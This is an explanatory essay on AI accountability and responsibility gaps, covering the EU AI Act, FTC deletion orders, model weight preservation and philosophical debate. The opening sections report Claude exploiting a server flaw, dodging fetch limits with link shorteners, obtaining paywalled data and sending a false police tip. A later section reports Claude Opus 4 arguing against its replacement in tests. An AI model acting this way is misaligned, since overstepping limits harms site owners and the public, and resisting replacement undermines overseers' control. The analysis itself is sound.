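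These monitors are the closest current equivalent to the agencies that Floridi and Sanders thought might police artificial agents, but each company polices its own agents, on its own computers and at its own expense. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work and paused some training. Ending a task stops only one running copy of the model, so if the fault is in the model's weights, the alert to a human is probably the more important part of the system.

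Anthropic came closer to moral criticism of its models in an assessment it published in September. It identified two recurring problems. One was "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was "recklessness", which Anthropic defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

In criminal law, recklessness is a guilty state of mind, which roughly means knowing about an unreasonable risk and taking it anyway. Anthropic's definition is looser, and could describe a pattern in what the model does without any claim about what it knows. Still, the term places some of the fault in the model, not only in the badly configured test, and an engineer would hardly use it for an unreliable valve.

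The word made little difference to who had to answer for the incidents. Anthropic and its staff had to explain them, and the company agreed to let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR could read records of what the models did as evidence and question employees, whom the company allowed to share confidential information.

### The false police tip

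On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and obtained data that should have required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal impact on the world. Some involved US government agency websites, so the company notified each agency and briefed the White House.

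The best-known incident happened in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police later found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam, and no investigator had received it. Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

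The false tip was clearly a morally qualifiable action, since it could have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes. But the police told "technology companies" to prevent such submissions, and *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they criticised Anthropic for the delay. This was sensible, because anyone who lets a program act on random web pages should expect it to find forms that matter to somebody.

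Anthropic responded by modifying its training and disconnecting its models from the live internet during all internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also describes the disconnection. It looks like Floridi and Sanders's second measure, removal to a disconnected part of the network, but they wanted to isolate an agent that had done wrong, whereas Anthropic restricted an activity. The suspension didn't single out Haiku 4.5 and also covered models that had never misused a website.

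Because other models might do the same thing, that makes sense as a safety measure but would be unfair as a punishment. It mainly hurts Anthropic's researchers, who lose a realistic test. It may eventually hurt customers too, since a model may behave differently on the real web than on a copy.

### What European authorities can order

The companies chose these remedies themselves. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also allows public authorities to impose them. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

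Article 20 applies to providers, the companies that put such systems on the market. A provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall covers systems that customers already have. Because software can't be physically returned, recall can mean disabling it remotely. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous.

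Article 79 of the EU AI Act is enforced by national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also deals with unsafe toys and appliances. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers that refuse.

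Articles 79 and 93 have applied since 2 August 2026. Articles 20 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems on the same day, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by other safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, authorities can therefore order corrections, but most of the high-risk rules they will enforce don't yet apply.

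Article 82 comes closest to censure without blame. It deals with a high-risk system that complies with every rule but turns out to be dangerous. The authority must then require the company to remove the danger, even though the company has done nothing wrong. The order still goes to the company, which has to pay for the correction.

### Orders to destroy models

Of these measures, deletion sounds most like punishment. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered it several times under the name "algorithmic disgorgement". In law, disgorgement means making someone give up what they gained by doing wrong.

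The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception. The order covered any algorithms or equations that came even partly from that data (Mintz 2024). The firm had already gone bankrupt, so the order can't have affected it much. In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy every model built even partly with data it had obtained illegally.

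Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum settlement "an important course correction" in a statement that Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote. He complained that the commission had previously let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from ill-gotten data. A company that must delete the photographs but can keep the model loses very little, because it trained the model to make money and may no longer need them.

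The FTC's order did not depend on what the model did, so Everalbum would have had to destroy its facial recognition even if it was accurate and harmless. This is almost the reverse of the old English deodand, because the FTC makes an owner who broke the law destroy a possibly harmless object.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* recounts how the remedy has since spread to other kinds of case. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Employees followed some of them around the shop or searched them. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC's complaint was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as checking the system's accuracy, although the order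 looks more like censure in this case because the system's behaviour did matter.

The harm caused by deletion depends greatly on the model. CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* considers a company that trained a large language model on improperly obtained data. Destroying a small facial recognition model may ruin one product, but destroying a large language model could disrupt thousands of businesses that had no part in collecting the data. That is a reason to make the remedy proportionate to the wrong, perhaps by requiring the company to retrain the model or give up its profits.

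The FTC may now be ordering deletion less often. Under its former chair Lina Khan, privacy settlements often required it, including those with Amazon and Weight Watchers. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said all options remained available but that a remedy must "actually solve the problem". On the same day, the FTC released a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas that required no deletion. The FTC hasn't given up the power to order deletion, and its earlier orders still bind the companies that survive, because FTC orders normally last 20 years.

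### Keeping retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, and records any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it does not promise to act on them.

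The company gave several reasons. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The company also cited safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it sometimes misbehaved when the scenario offered none. Anthropic hopes that retiring models more gently will give them less reason to resist.

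The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The model's interview answers included a request for somewhere to share its reflections, so the company gave it a newsletter. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company remains uncertain about its models' moral status, and warns that answers in such interviews can depend on context and on the model's trust in the company.

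### When deletion might wrong the model

If a model has no interests, deleting it is maintenance, and only its owners and users have grounds to complain. If it has interests, it is a moral patient, and deletion might harm it by frustrating a preference or depriving it of future experiences worth having. The person who ordered the deletion would then have to justify that harm.

Floridi and Sanders hold that an artificial agent deserves no blame, so nobody could justify deleting a model on the grounds that it deserved it. If the model could be harmed, its position would be like that of a dangerous dog or a healthy-looking traveller in quarantine. People may restrict such beings to protect others, and may even destroy the dog, but they should first check whether something milder would work. Disconnecting the model and keeping a backup is milder than deleting it, and would usually protect the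 public just as well.

This argument doesn't require anyone to believe that models have interests. A demolition crew that thinks there is a small chance someone is inside a building will search it before setting off the explosives, because searching takes little effort and the mistake would be irreversible. Storing weights is cheap. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, though protecting that drive from theft costs more than the storage.

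It is less clear what preservation would do for the model. *Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's promise as a precedent but doubts that it helps models much directly. One difficulty is knowing what the moral patient would be. If it is the model's weights, keeping them preserves at least the possibility of running the model again, but the benefit depends on somebody eventually doing so. If it is a single running copy, with its own record of a conversation, then ending the conversation might matter more than retiring the model, and storing the weights would do little for that copy.

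Some models may also be too dangerous to keep. *On model weight preservation* describes a hypothetical model with severely dangerous abilities, such as making biological weapons. If Anthropic had to shut it down in an emergency but kept the weights, someone might later steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them elsewhere. The essay concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to preserve the weights. This seems right, since a slight chance of wronging a model can't outweigh a serious risk to many people. A company can therefore take a model's interests seriously and still delete it.

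Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, rejects the whole approach. He maintains that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, and in a 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI" he called work on model welfare premature and dangerous. He feared that people would mistake machines' apparent feelings for real ones and campaign for the machines' rights. He added in December 2026 that models will become very hard to control if their makers train them to believe that their welfare matters, TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*.

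Suleyman is right to distrust what models say about themselves. Models learn from text written by people, most of whom do not want to die, so a model could produce a plea for its life even if it had nothing to lose. Such a plea is poor evidence, but the model could still have interests, and people who are unsure can reasonably keep a cheap backup.

Suleyman's argument about control is stronger, because it would apply even if models did have interests. It also conflicts with Anthropic's hope that considerate treatment will make models less likely to resist retirement. To help settle this, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without material about their own welfare, tell each that it will soon be replaced, and compare how often they resist. If Suleyman were right, a company could still store the weights and leave material about welfare out of training.

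### Censure or product safety?

The AI Act is a good test of whether current practice follows the 2004 proposal, because it covers much the same machines. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy, infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings, and may adapt after release. These features are close to Floridi and Sanders's autonomy, interactivity and adaptability, though the Act does not require adaptation. The Act places every duty on the people and companies that make, sell or use these systems.

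OpenAI, Anthropic and the FTC all act on the system but expect a company to explain what happened, change its procedures and pay. This is ordinary product regulation, with more monitoring than most products need. Companies have adopted one distinctive part of the 2004 proposal, the written code of conduct for machines. Their use of words such as "reckless" suggests that their engineers sometimes find it natural to judge a model's conduct, but they use those judgements to decide what to fix. Preserving a model's weights fits product regulation least well, and it treats the model as a possible victim, whether or not it has done anything wrong.

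## Does an accountable machine close the responsibility gap?

Product regulation can determine who has to repair a machine and who pays, but not whether anybody deserves blame for what the machine did. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there will often be nobody to blame. Floridi and Sanders proposed treating such machines as accountable that same year, which raises the question of whether their proposal solves his problem.

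### The learning lift

Matthias relies on Fischer and Ravizza's condition of control, which he takes to include knowledge of the relevant facts. With most machines, it is easy to see who meets this condition. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

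His argument is that this arrangement fails for a machine that learns while people are using it:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control.
2. A manual gives the operator control by specifying how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it behaves, in response to surroundings that its maker may never have seen.
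4. So no manual can specify its behaviour, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control it.
5. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts in an office tower. The software that controls them uses reinforcement learning, so it tries different ways of assigning the lifts and keeps those that reduce waiting times. It has to keep learning because traffic in the building keeps changing, for instance when a conference fills one floor for a week. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer didn't program that wait. It may even have a mathematical proof that the average wait will eventually approach the shortest possible, but the proof doesn't rule out bad decisions while the software is learning by trial and error.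 Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold the manufacturer responsible for the executive's wait.

But the manufacturer could predict that some waits would be long, even if it could not predict this one. It could have added a fixed rule that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the learning software recommends. If it didn't, it was at fault in the ordinary way. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point, though many of his critics consider it the main one.

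Another example is harder to fix with a rule. A vehicle on Mars takes pictures of the ground it crosses and records how difficult each crossing was, so that it can avoid similar ground in future. It then falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sensible, the code was correct, and the vehicle acted on what it had learnt after landing. Here there may be no one to blame. But Matthias first describes a vehicle that cannot learn, which a technician steers by radio. It falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the 20 minutes that signals take to reach Mars. Nobody is to blame for that loss either, and Matthias says that society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. It isn't obvious why losing the vehicle that learns should be more troubling than losing the one steered by radio.

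So neither example fully supports Matthias's argument. In the lift case someone is probably to blame, and the Mars vehicle case looks like an accident. He could reply that people can tolerate harm without a culprit only while it is rare. He expected machines to take over more and more work that no simpler program could do, and he didn't think it realistic to give them up.

### From coder to creator

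Matthias thought programmers had gradually been losing control. Someone who writes a program line by line in a language such as C can read every instruction, so any error is hers and she can find it. Someone who uses a logic language supplies facts and rules and lets the system search for conclusions, perhaps in an order she doesn't know, but she can still read the rules and correct a false one. A neural network stores what it has learnt in a large table of numbers instead of in readable rules, so its maker has to work out what it has learnt by testing how it responds.

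If the network also learns in use, test results may soon be out of date. In genetic programming, random variation and selection produce the program, so nobody writes it. And a program that moves around the internet may do harm that its maker doesn't discover until much later. Matthias says the programmer has by then gone from coder to "creator of software organisms".

Today's language models are more like ordinary neural networks than like the lifts at the end of this list, because their makers usually leave the weights fixed after training. Testing is therefore more useful for language models, since the model that passes is the one people will use, whereas the lifts will be following different rules a month after their last test. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one request out of 10,000. If its maker tries 10,000 typical requests, the chance of missing the fault is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000,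 or about 37 per cent. With 50,000 requests, the chance is below 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble what users will ask.

Much of Matthias's worry applies to language models even though their weights don't change during use. Users can type whatever they like, so no manual could list how the model will respond. The operator therefore lacks the control that a manual is supposed to provide.

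Agents built on language models are closer to the lifts. Some keep notes from one task to the next and act differently because of them, so they adapt, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, at any level of abstraction that includes the notes. But the notes are often in plain English, so a person can read them and delete a mistaken one, as with a rule in a logic program. She may still be unable to tell how the model will act on the rest. Learning in use seems to have played no part in the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police.

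### Weapons and child soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, made a similar argument about weapons, where it is much harder to accept that nobody is to blame. His example is an uncrewed aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can take responsibility for the people it kills. Otherwise, he thinks, one side treats the other like vermin, and the relatives of the dead cannot find out who decided on the killing or why. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is also part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

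Sparrow compares the programmers of such an aircraft to parents whose children have left home and who no longer answer for what those children do. The commander is a better candidate for responsibility, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But the aircraft selected its target, unlike a stray shell, and Sparrow thinks that blaming the officer becomes less fair the more the machine really chooses. The machine itself could be responsible only if it could suffer punishment in a way that people took seriously. For example, if they punished the wrong aircraft, they would have to feel that they owed it something. An army with such machines would also have to worry about their deaths, which would defeat the purpose of sending them instead of soldiers.

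Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Commanders do not fully control child soldiers' decisions, but the children don't understand the moral significance of their actions well enough to be responsible for them. He thinks machines will soon be in the same position, too autonomous for us to attribute their actions to somebody else but not autonomous enough to be responsible. In an endnote, he cites Floridi and Sanders as writers who think machines can act. Their category of agents that are accountable but not responsible is very close to the one he describes, but he sees it as a reason not to use the weapons, while they saw it as a useful discovery.

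The comparison with child soldiers can also support the opposite conclusion. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, points out that most people would blame the officer who gave the child a gun. The officer knew that the child might kill civilians and that he would not be able to prevent it, but he armed the child anyway. His later lack of control hardly excuses him, because he chose to put himself in that position.

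### The retribution gap

Even if nobody is to blame for what a machine did, strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate the victims. But *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that compensation would not satisfy victims' wish to see someone punished. Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people who claim to favour deterrence often punish according to what the offender deserves. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. The robots will not deserve punishment, and their makers rarely will, because on Danaher's account makers deserve it only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. When a large team builds a robot that kills someone, each member's share of the blame may be tiny compared with the death.

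A strict retributivist could answer that there is no gap, because retributivism requires people to punish those who deserve it, and in these cases no one who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this. His gap is between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves, and he is interested in how people will respond to it. They may choose a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take the law into their own hands. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg near Phoenix in 2018, people in the area threw rocks at another company's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, some of them apparently in revenge. But that death did have a culprit, the test driver, who had been looking at her phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment five years later.

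Danaher also sees an opportunity for people who want to replace retribution with a system that aims only to reduce harm, much like the one Floridi and Sanders proposed for machines. But manufacturers might take advantage of how people assign blame. In studies that Danaher cites, people held robots less responsible if the robots looked less human or explained what they were doing. A company could therefore encourage customers to blame its robot by making it look more human and not having it explain its actions.

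### Four gaps

Things other than blame may also be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
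| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A welfare office that relies on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or will to prevent harm | A manager who considers only the technical benefits of a product |

The first three gaps concern what has already happened, and the last concerns what people ought to do next. These gaps can arise even when the software does not learn. Welfare officials once met claimants and used their own judgement. When software takes over, much of that judgement passes to programmers and data analysts. Claimants never meet them, and they may work for a firm that refuses to disclose how its system works. The claimant would still get no explanation if the program used only fixed rules.

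Active responsibility can fail in two ways. Some people, like the manager in the table, do not realise they have a duty. Others know their duty but can't carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but have had too little training, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors to use it unlawfully.

### The two 2004 papers together

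Matthias's argument is about people. Floridi and Sanders's claim that it makes no sense to blame a program is about machines. Put together, they give the following argument:

1. A learning machine sometimes causes harm for which no human being is responsible, because nobody could have predicted or controlled it.
2. The machine is accountable for the harm but not responsible, because it lacks the right intentional states.
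3. There are no other candidates.
4. So sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, describes the responsibility gap in this two-sided way, though he doesn't think the way people use current AI creates one. If both halves are true, calling the machine accountable does nothing to close the culpability gap. Floridi and Sanders's view includes one of the premises that imply this gap.

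Matthias concluded that the errors of learning machines "must be attributed to the machine itself and not to its designer or operator". The first half of this is close to calling the machine the accountable source of its errors. But he didn't think that attributing errors to the machine solved anything, since it was part of his reason for believing in the responsibility gap.

Together, the two views can make the gap look wider than it is. Floridi and Sanders hold that nobody can be responsible for something without being its source. From this and the second half of Matthias's sentence, a reader can infer that designers and operators are never responsible for such errors, without asking what they knew or what precautions they took. The inference fails if harm can have more than one source, as the broken greenhouse did. Matthias's sentence leaves no room for that possibility, although Floridi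 and Sanders's definition does.

Thresholds don't help with blame either. Matthias considered the possibility that engineers could predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, knowing, for example, that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best possible performance. He replied that such predictions don't rule out errors, and so don't help someone who wants to know who is responsible for one. Similarly, someone who misses a job offer because of an email filter may learn that the filter is within its tolerance and still not know whether anybody was at fault.

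Floridi and Sanders could say that they never tried to fill the gap, only to prevent more harm when there was no culprit to find. That aim is reasonable, but it leaves the culpability gap open, and they would need to argue separately that this is acceptable.

The proposal might do more for the other three gaps. Knowing which copy of a system a harm came from helps a little with moral accountability. But a person still has to explain the harm, and she may not be able to if the system is a large neural network.

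Public accountability could benefit more. Suppose a welfare office had to publish the threshold function and tolerance for its software before using it. A claimant who had wrongly lost her benefits could then ask whether the system was within its limits, who had chosen them, and why they thought one wrongful refusal in 200 was acceptable. Officials would find these questions harder to avoid than a general complaint about the computer. This depends on a law requiring the office to publish and reply, and the claimant could use that law whether or not anybody called the software accountable.

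Making an agent accountable could strengthen or weaken active responsibility. An organisation that assigns named employees to monitor and modify the agent gives those employees a clear duty to prevent harm. But a manager who hears that the program is accountable may conclude that she is not accountable herself.

### Is there really a gap?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides writers on responsibility gaps into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who think they exist but are not very worrying, and those who are worried. Tigard, who wrote *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, belongs to the first group. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for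 blame either, then the demand that someone be responsible was a mistake, so there is still no gap.

The second half of the dilemma is too quick. Suppose a bus driver runs a red light and kills a cyclist. The driver is to blame, and the cyclist's family can demand an explanation and an apology from him. If a self-driving bus does the same thing and nobody was negligent, the family has lost something it would have had with a human driver. "Gap" seems a fair word for that difference, though Tigard may be right that insisting on a culprit would be unreasonable. How much the difference matters is a further question.

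Another philosopher, Peter Königs, argued in 2022 that believers in the gap had not explained clearly enough when it occurs or why it should worry anyone. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had already given a reason not to worry. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care, and we accept this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know fairly well what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a learning system that several companies have built and its users keep changing. The objection is good, though better standards could reduce the problem it describes.

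*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes that responsibility requires control. In its example, a man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He has no control over the car when it hits her, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and took it. The chapter argues that the owner of a self-driving car is in the same position, since she knows the car might hit someone even though she cannot predict when. It adds that anyone who disagrees has to show a relevant difference between the two cases.

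The man with epilepsy exposes cyclists to more danger than other drivers do, whereas the owner of a self-driving car exposes them to less if the car is safer than she would be at the wheel. It would be odd to blame her for choosing the safer way to travel, even if the car eventually hit somebody. The argument works much better against a commander who deploys a weapon he has reason to think is unreliable, or a company that releases a car without testing it properly. The chapter also concedes that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

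Köhler suggests a simpler model. People often use agents that are not responsible for what they do, such as dogs, and we do not think this creates a mysterious gap in responsibility. When a farmer sends his dog to bring in the sheep and it chases them onto a road, he answers for the result, because the dog was his instrument. On this view, current AI systems are instruments too, however many decisions they make for themselves. The model fits cases where an agent does its task badly. It is less clear whether it fits cases where an agent does something that nobody wanted and that has little to do with the task, though a farmer who let his dog loose in a town would have a poor excuse if he said he had only sent it to fetch the newspaper.

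The chapter adds that the gap, if there is one, may matter less than people think. One purpose of blame is to prevent the same thing from happening again, and a programmer can sometimes do that by repairing the machine. This is also the best argument for Floridi and Sanders's censure. Another purpose is to affirm that the victim mattered, which the chapter says we can do in other ways, such as by holding a funeral. But the family doesn't learn from a funeral whether somebody wronged the victim.

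Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that this debate repeats an older one about responsibility, and that a key question in both is how much importance to give Strawson's reactive attitudes. That seems right. People who think resentment and forgiveness are essential to moral life will feel that something is missing when a machine kills somebody and there is no one to resent, while those content to manage harm as engineers do won't see a problem.

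### Gaps worth having

In his 2022 paper, Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. For example, a doctor may have two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, and be able to save only one. She has a duty to each, so whichever she chooses, she will have failed the other. Danaher calls this a tragic choice. She may persuade herself that the answer was obvious, make the decision and suffer for it, or leave it to a colleague, who then suffers instead. A machine could make the choice without distress. This spares people only if they do not then look for somebody to blame for it, so the benefit depends on leaving the gap open.

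Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and requires the machine to be reliable. He adds that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions for themselves. He also considers the objection that companies would use tragic choices as an excuse. Facebook, for example, once let advertisers target antisemitic categories of users that its software had generated, and blamed the complexity of the system when this came to light. Danaher replies that institutions should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. Facebook's choice wasn't tragic, since the company could have checked the categories.

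A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to choose the machine's criteria. If a hospital's software gives priority to the patient with more years left to live, the hospital's managers have already decided against the 80-year-old and everyone like her. If the software instead learns from doctors' past decisions, the managers have decided to repeat those. Danaher acknowledges that algorithms can make such conflicts more obvious, as happened when researchers trying to make risk scores for criminal defendants fair found that several reasonable definitions of fairness were incompatible. The software may still spare the doctor on duty from making the choice, which has some value. But the managers can reasonably expect questions about the rule, so the hospital has mostly shifted responsibility to them rather than removed it.

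### Taking responsibility

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose filling the gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing volunteer a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

Officers who agreed in advance to take the blame for a weapon's actions would be more careful about which weapons they approved. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it. A court would refuse a mother's sincere offer to go to prison in place of her son, because she didn't commit the crime. Danaher mentions the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they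 were doing. Many people think the verdict was unjust, and a prior agreement to take the blame would not have made it just.

In "Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener proposed that people take on something less than blame. He argued that a person can make herself answerable for harm by an AI system simply by saying so, much as people give consent, and that she can do this even after the harm has happened. She acquires a new duty to explain the harm to the victims but does not become guilty. This avoids the problem with the blank cheque, because it is not unjust to make somebody give an explanation that she volunteered to give.

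Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, has since argued that many people are answerable whether they volunteer or not. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. His main example is Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through sheer bad luck. All drivers have a duty to guard against collisions, so the child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply. He may only need to say that he did his best and could not stop in time. If he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would show contempt for them and their child.

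Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why the duty remains after the driver has taken every precaution. If a father promises to take his children to the beach and can't, his reason for taking them remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, a driver who tried to avoid killing anyone and failed still has reason to do what he can for the people he has harmed, including answering their questions. Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident reflected no judgement of the driver's.

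Now suppose that the lorry was driving itself. Engineers wrote the software, testers simulated unusual conditions, compliance officers checked it against the rules, designers chose when it would alert the person inside, and that person decided how closely to watch the road. All of them had some duty to guard against accidents, and if they also helped to cause this one, they are all answerable for it. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Similarly, if an AI agent sends a false report to the police, a developer, a tester and whoever gave it the task may each have to explain their part.

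It is harder to say which of them caused the accident. The lorry driver plainly did, but a tester who ran a thousand simulations and found nothing wrong may have made no difference to it. Even if they are all answerable, this narrows the moral accountability gap but not the culpability gap, because perhaps none of them deserves blame. And the parents could hear 50 people truthfully say they did their best without learning why their child died. The company could avoid this by asking one person to volunteer to answer for all of them, in the way Kiener suggested in 2022. To have anything to tell the parents, she would need access to the records and the authority to question the other 49.

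## Who should answer when nobody is at fault?

Kiener holds people answerable only if they had a duty to guard against the harm. Floridi's own later answer, in *Faultless responsibility* (2016), covers more people. It proposes that every agent that contributed causally to a harm should by default be fully responsible for it, whatever the agent intended. The paper doesn't discuss Matthias, but if it is right, his responsibility gap disappears, because an agent can then be responsible for things it could not control.

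### Harm from harmless steps

The paper is about distributed moral actions, which are good or evil outcomes of interactions among several agents when each agent's own step is morally neutral. Some of the agents may be programs. "Neutral" includes negligible steps, since almost anything, even scratching one's foot, could lead to disaster through some chain of events. One example is the tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer puts one more cow on a shared pasture and together they ruin it.

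Suppose that 2,000 households in a town own garden sprinklers with controllers that learn when water is cheap. During a dry summer, every controller settles on two in the morning. One night they all switch on together, the pressure in the mains drops, and firefighters cannot save a burning house. Nobody does wrong by watering a lawn at night. Suppose too that neither the manufacturer of the controllers nor the water company, which set the lower night rate, had reason to expect this.

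Floridi thinks ethics has neglected such cases because it concentrates on intentions, and people don't necessarily intend the effects of what they mean to do. Alice means to water her lawn, and watering it lowers the water pressure, but she doesn't mean to lower the pressure. Similarly, if Alice means to cause a, Bob means to cause b, and a and b together cause C, it doesn't follow that they mean to cause C. If they don't, anyone who thinks people are responsible only for what they intend must conclude that nobody is responsible for C.

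This is correct, but few philosophers hold such a narrow view. Most also blame people for negligence, like that of the driver who forgets to look in the mirror. A farmer who can see that the pasture is nearly bare is at fault for adding a cow, even if he doesn't intend to ruin it. The difficult cases are those like the sprinklers, where the contributors had no reason to foresee the result.

Floridi suggests starting from the patient, the person or thing that the action affects. He compares this to judging a meal by the food instead of by the cook or the cooking. A family that has lost its house is worse off whatever anybody intended, so we can call the outcome bad without knowing anyone's state of mind. We need a further argument to decide who should answer for it.

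### Tracing the outcome back

Floridi's mechanism has five steps, which would apply to the sprinklers as follows:

1. Identify the distributed moral action, here the loss of pressure.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it: the owners, their controllers, the manufacturer and the water company.
3. Treat each of them, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the outcome. The manufacturer might send out an update that makes each controller start at a random time.
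5. Repeat these steps until the outcome is good enough.

Under the third step, each of the 2,000 owners is responsible for the whole outcome, not just a share of it. An agent can override this default by showing that it took no part. An owner who had unplugged her controller before going on holiday could easily show this.

The idea of working backwards comes from back propagation, the usual method of training neural networks. A network passes its input forward through layers of connected nodes to produce an output. Training starts from the error in the output, calculates how a small change in the strength, or weight, of each connection would change that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Floridi says a society makes such adjustments through laws, codes of conduct and incentives.

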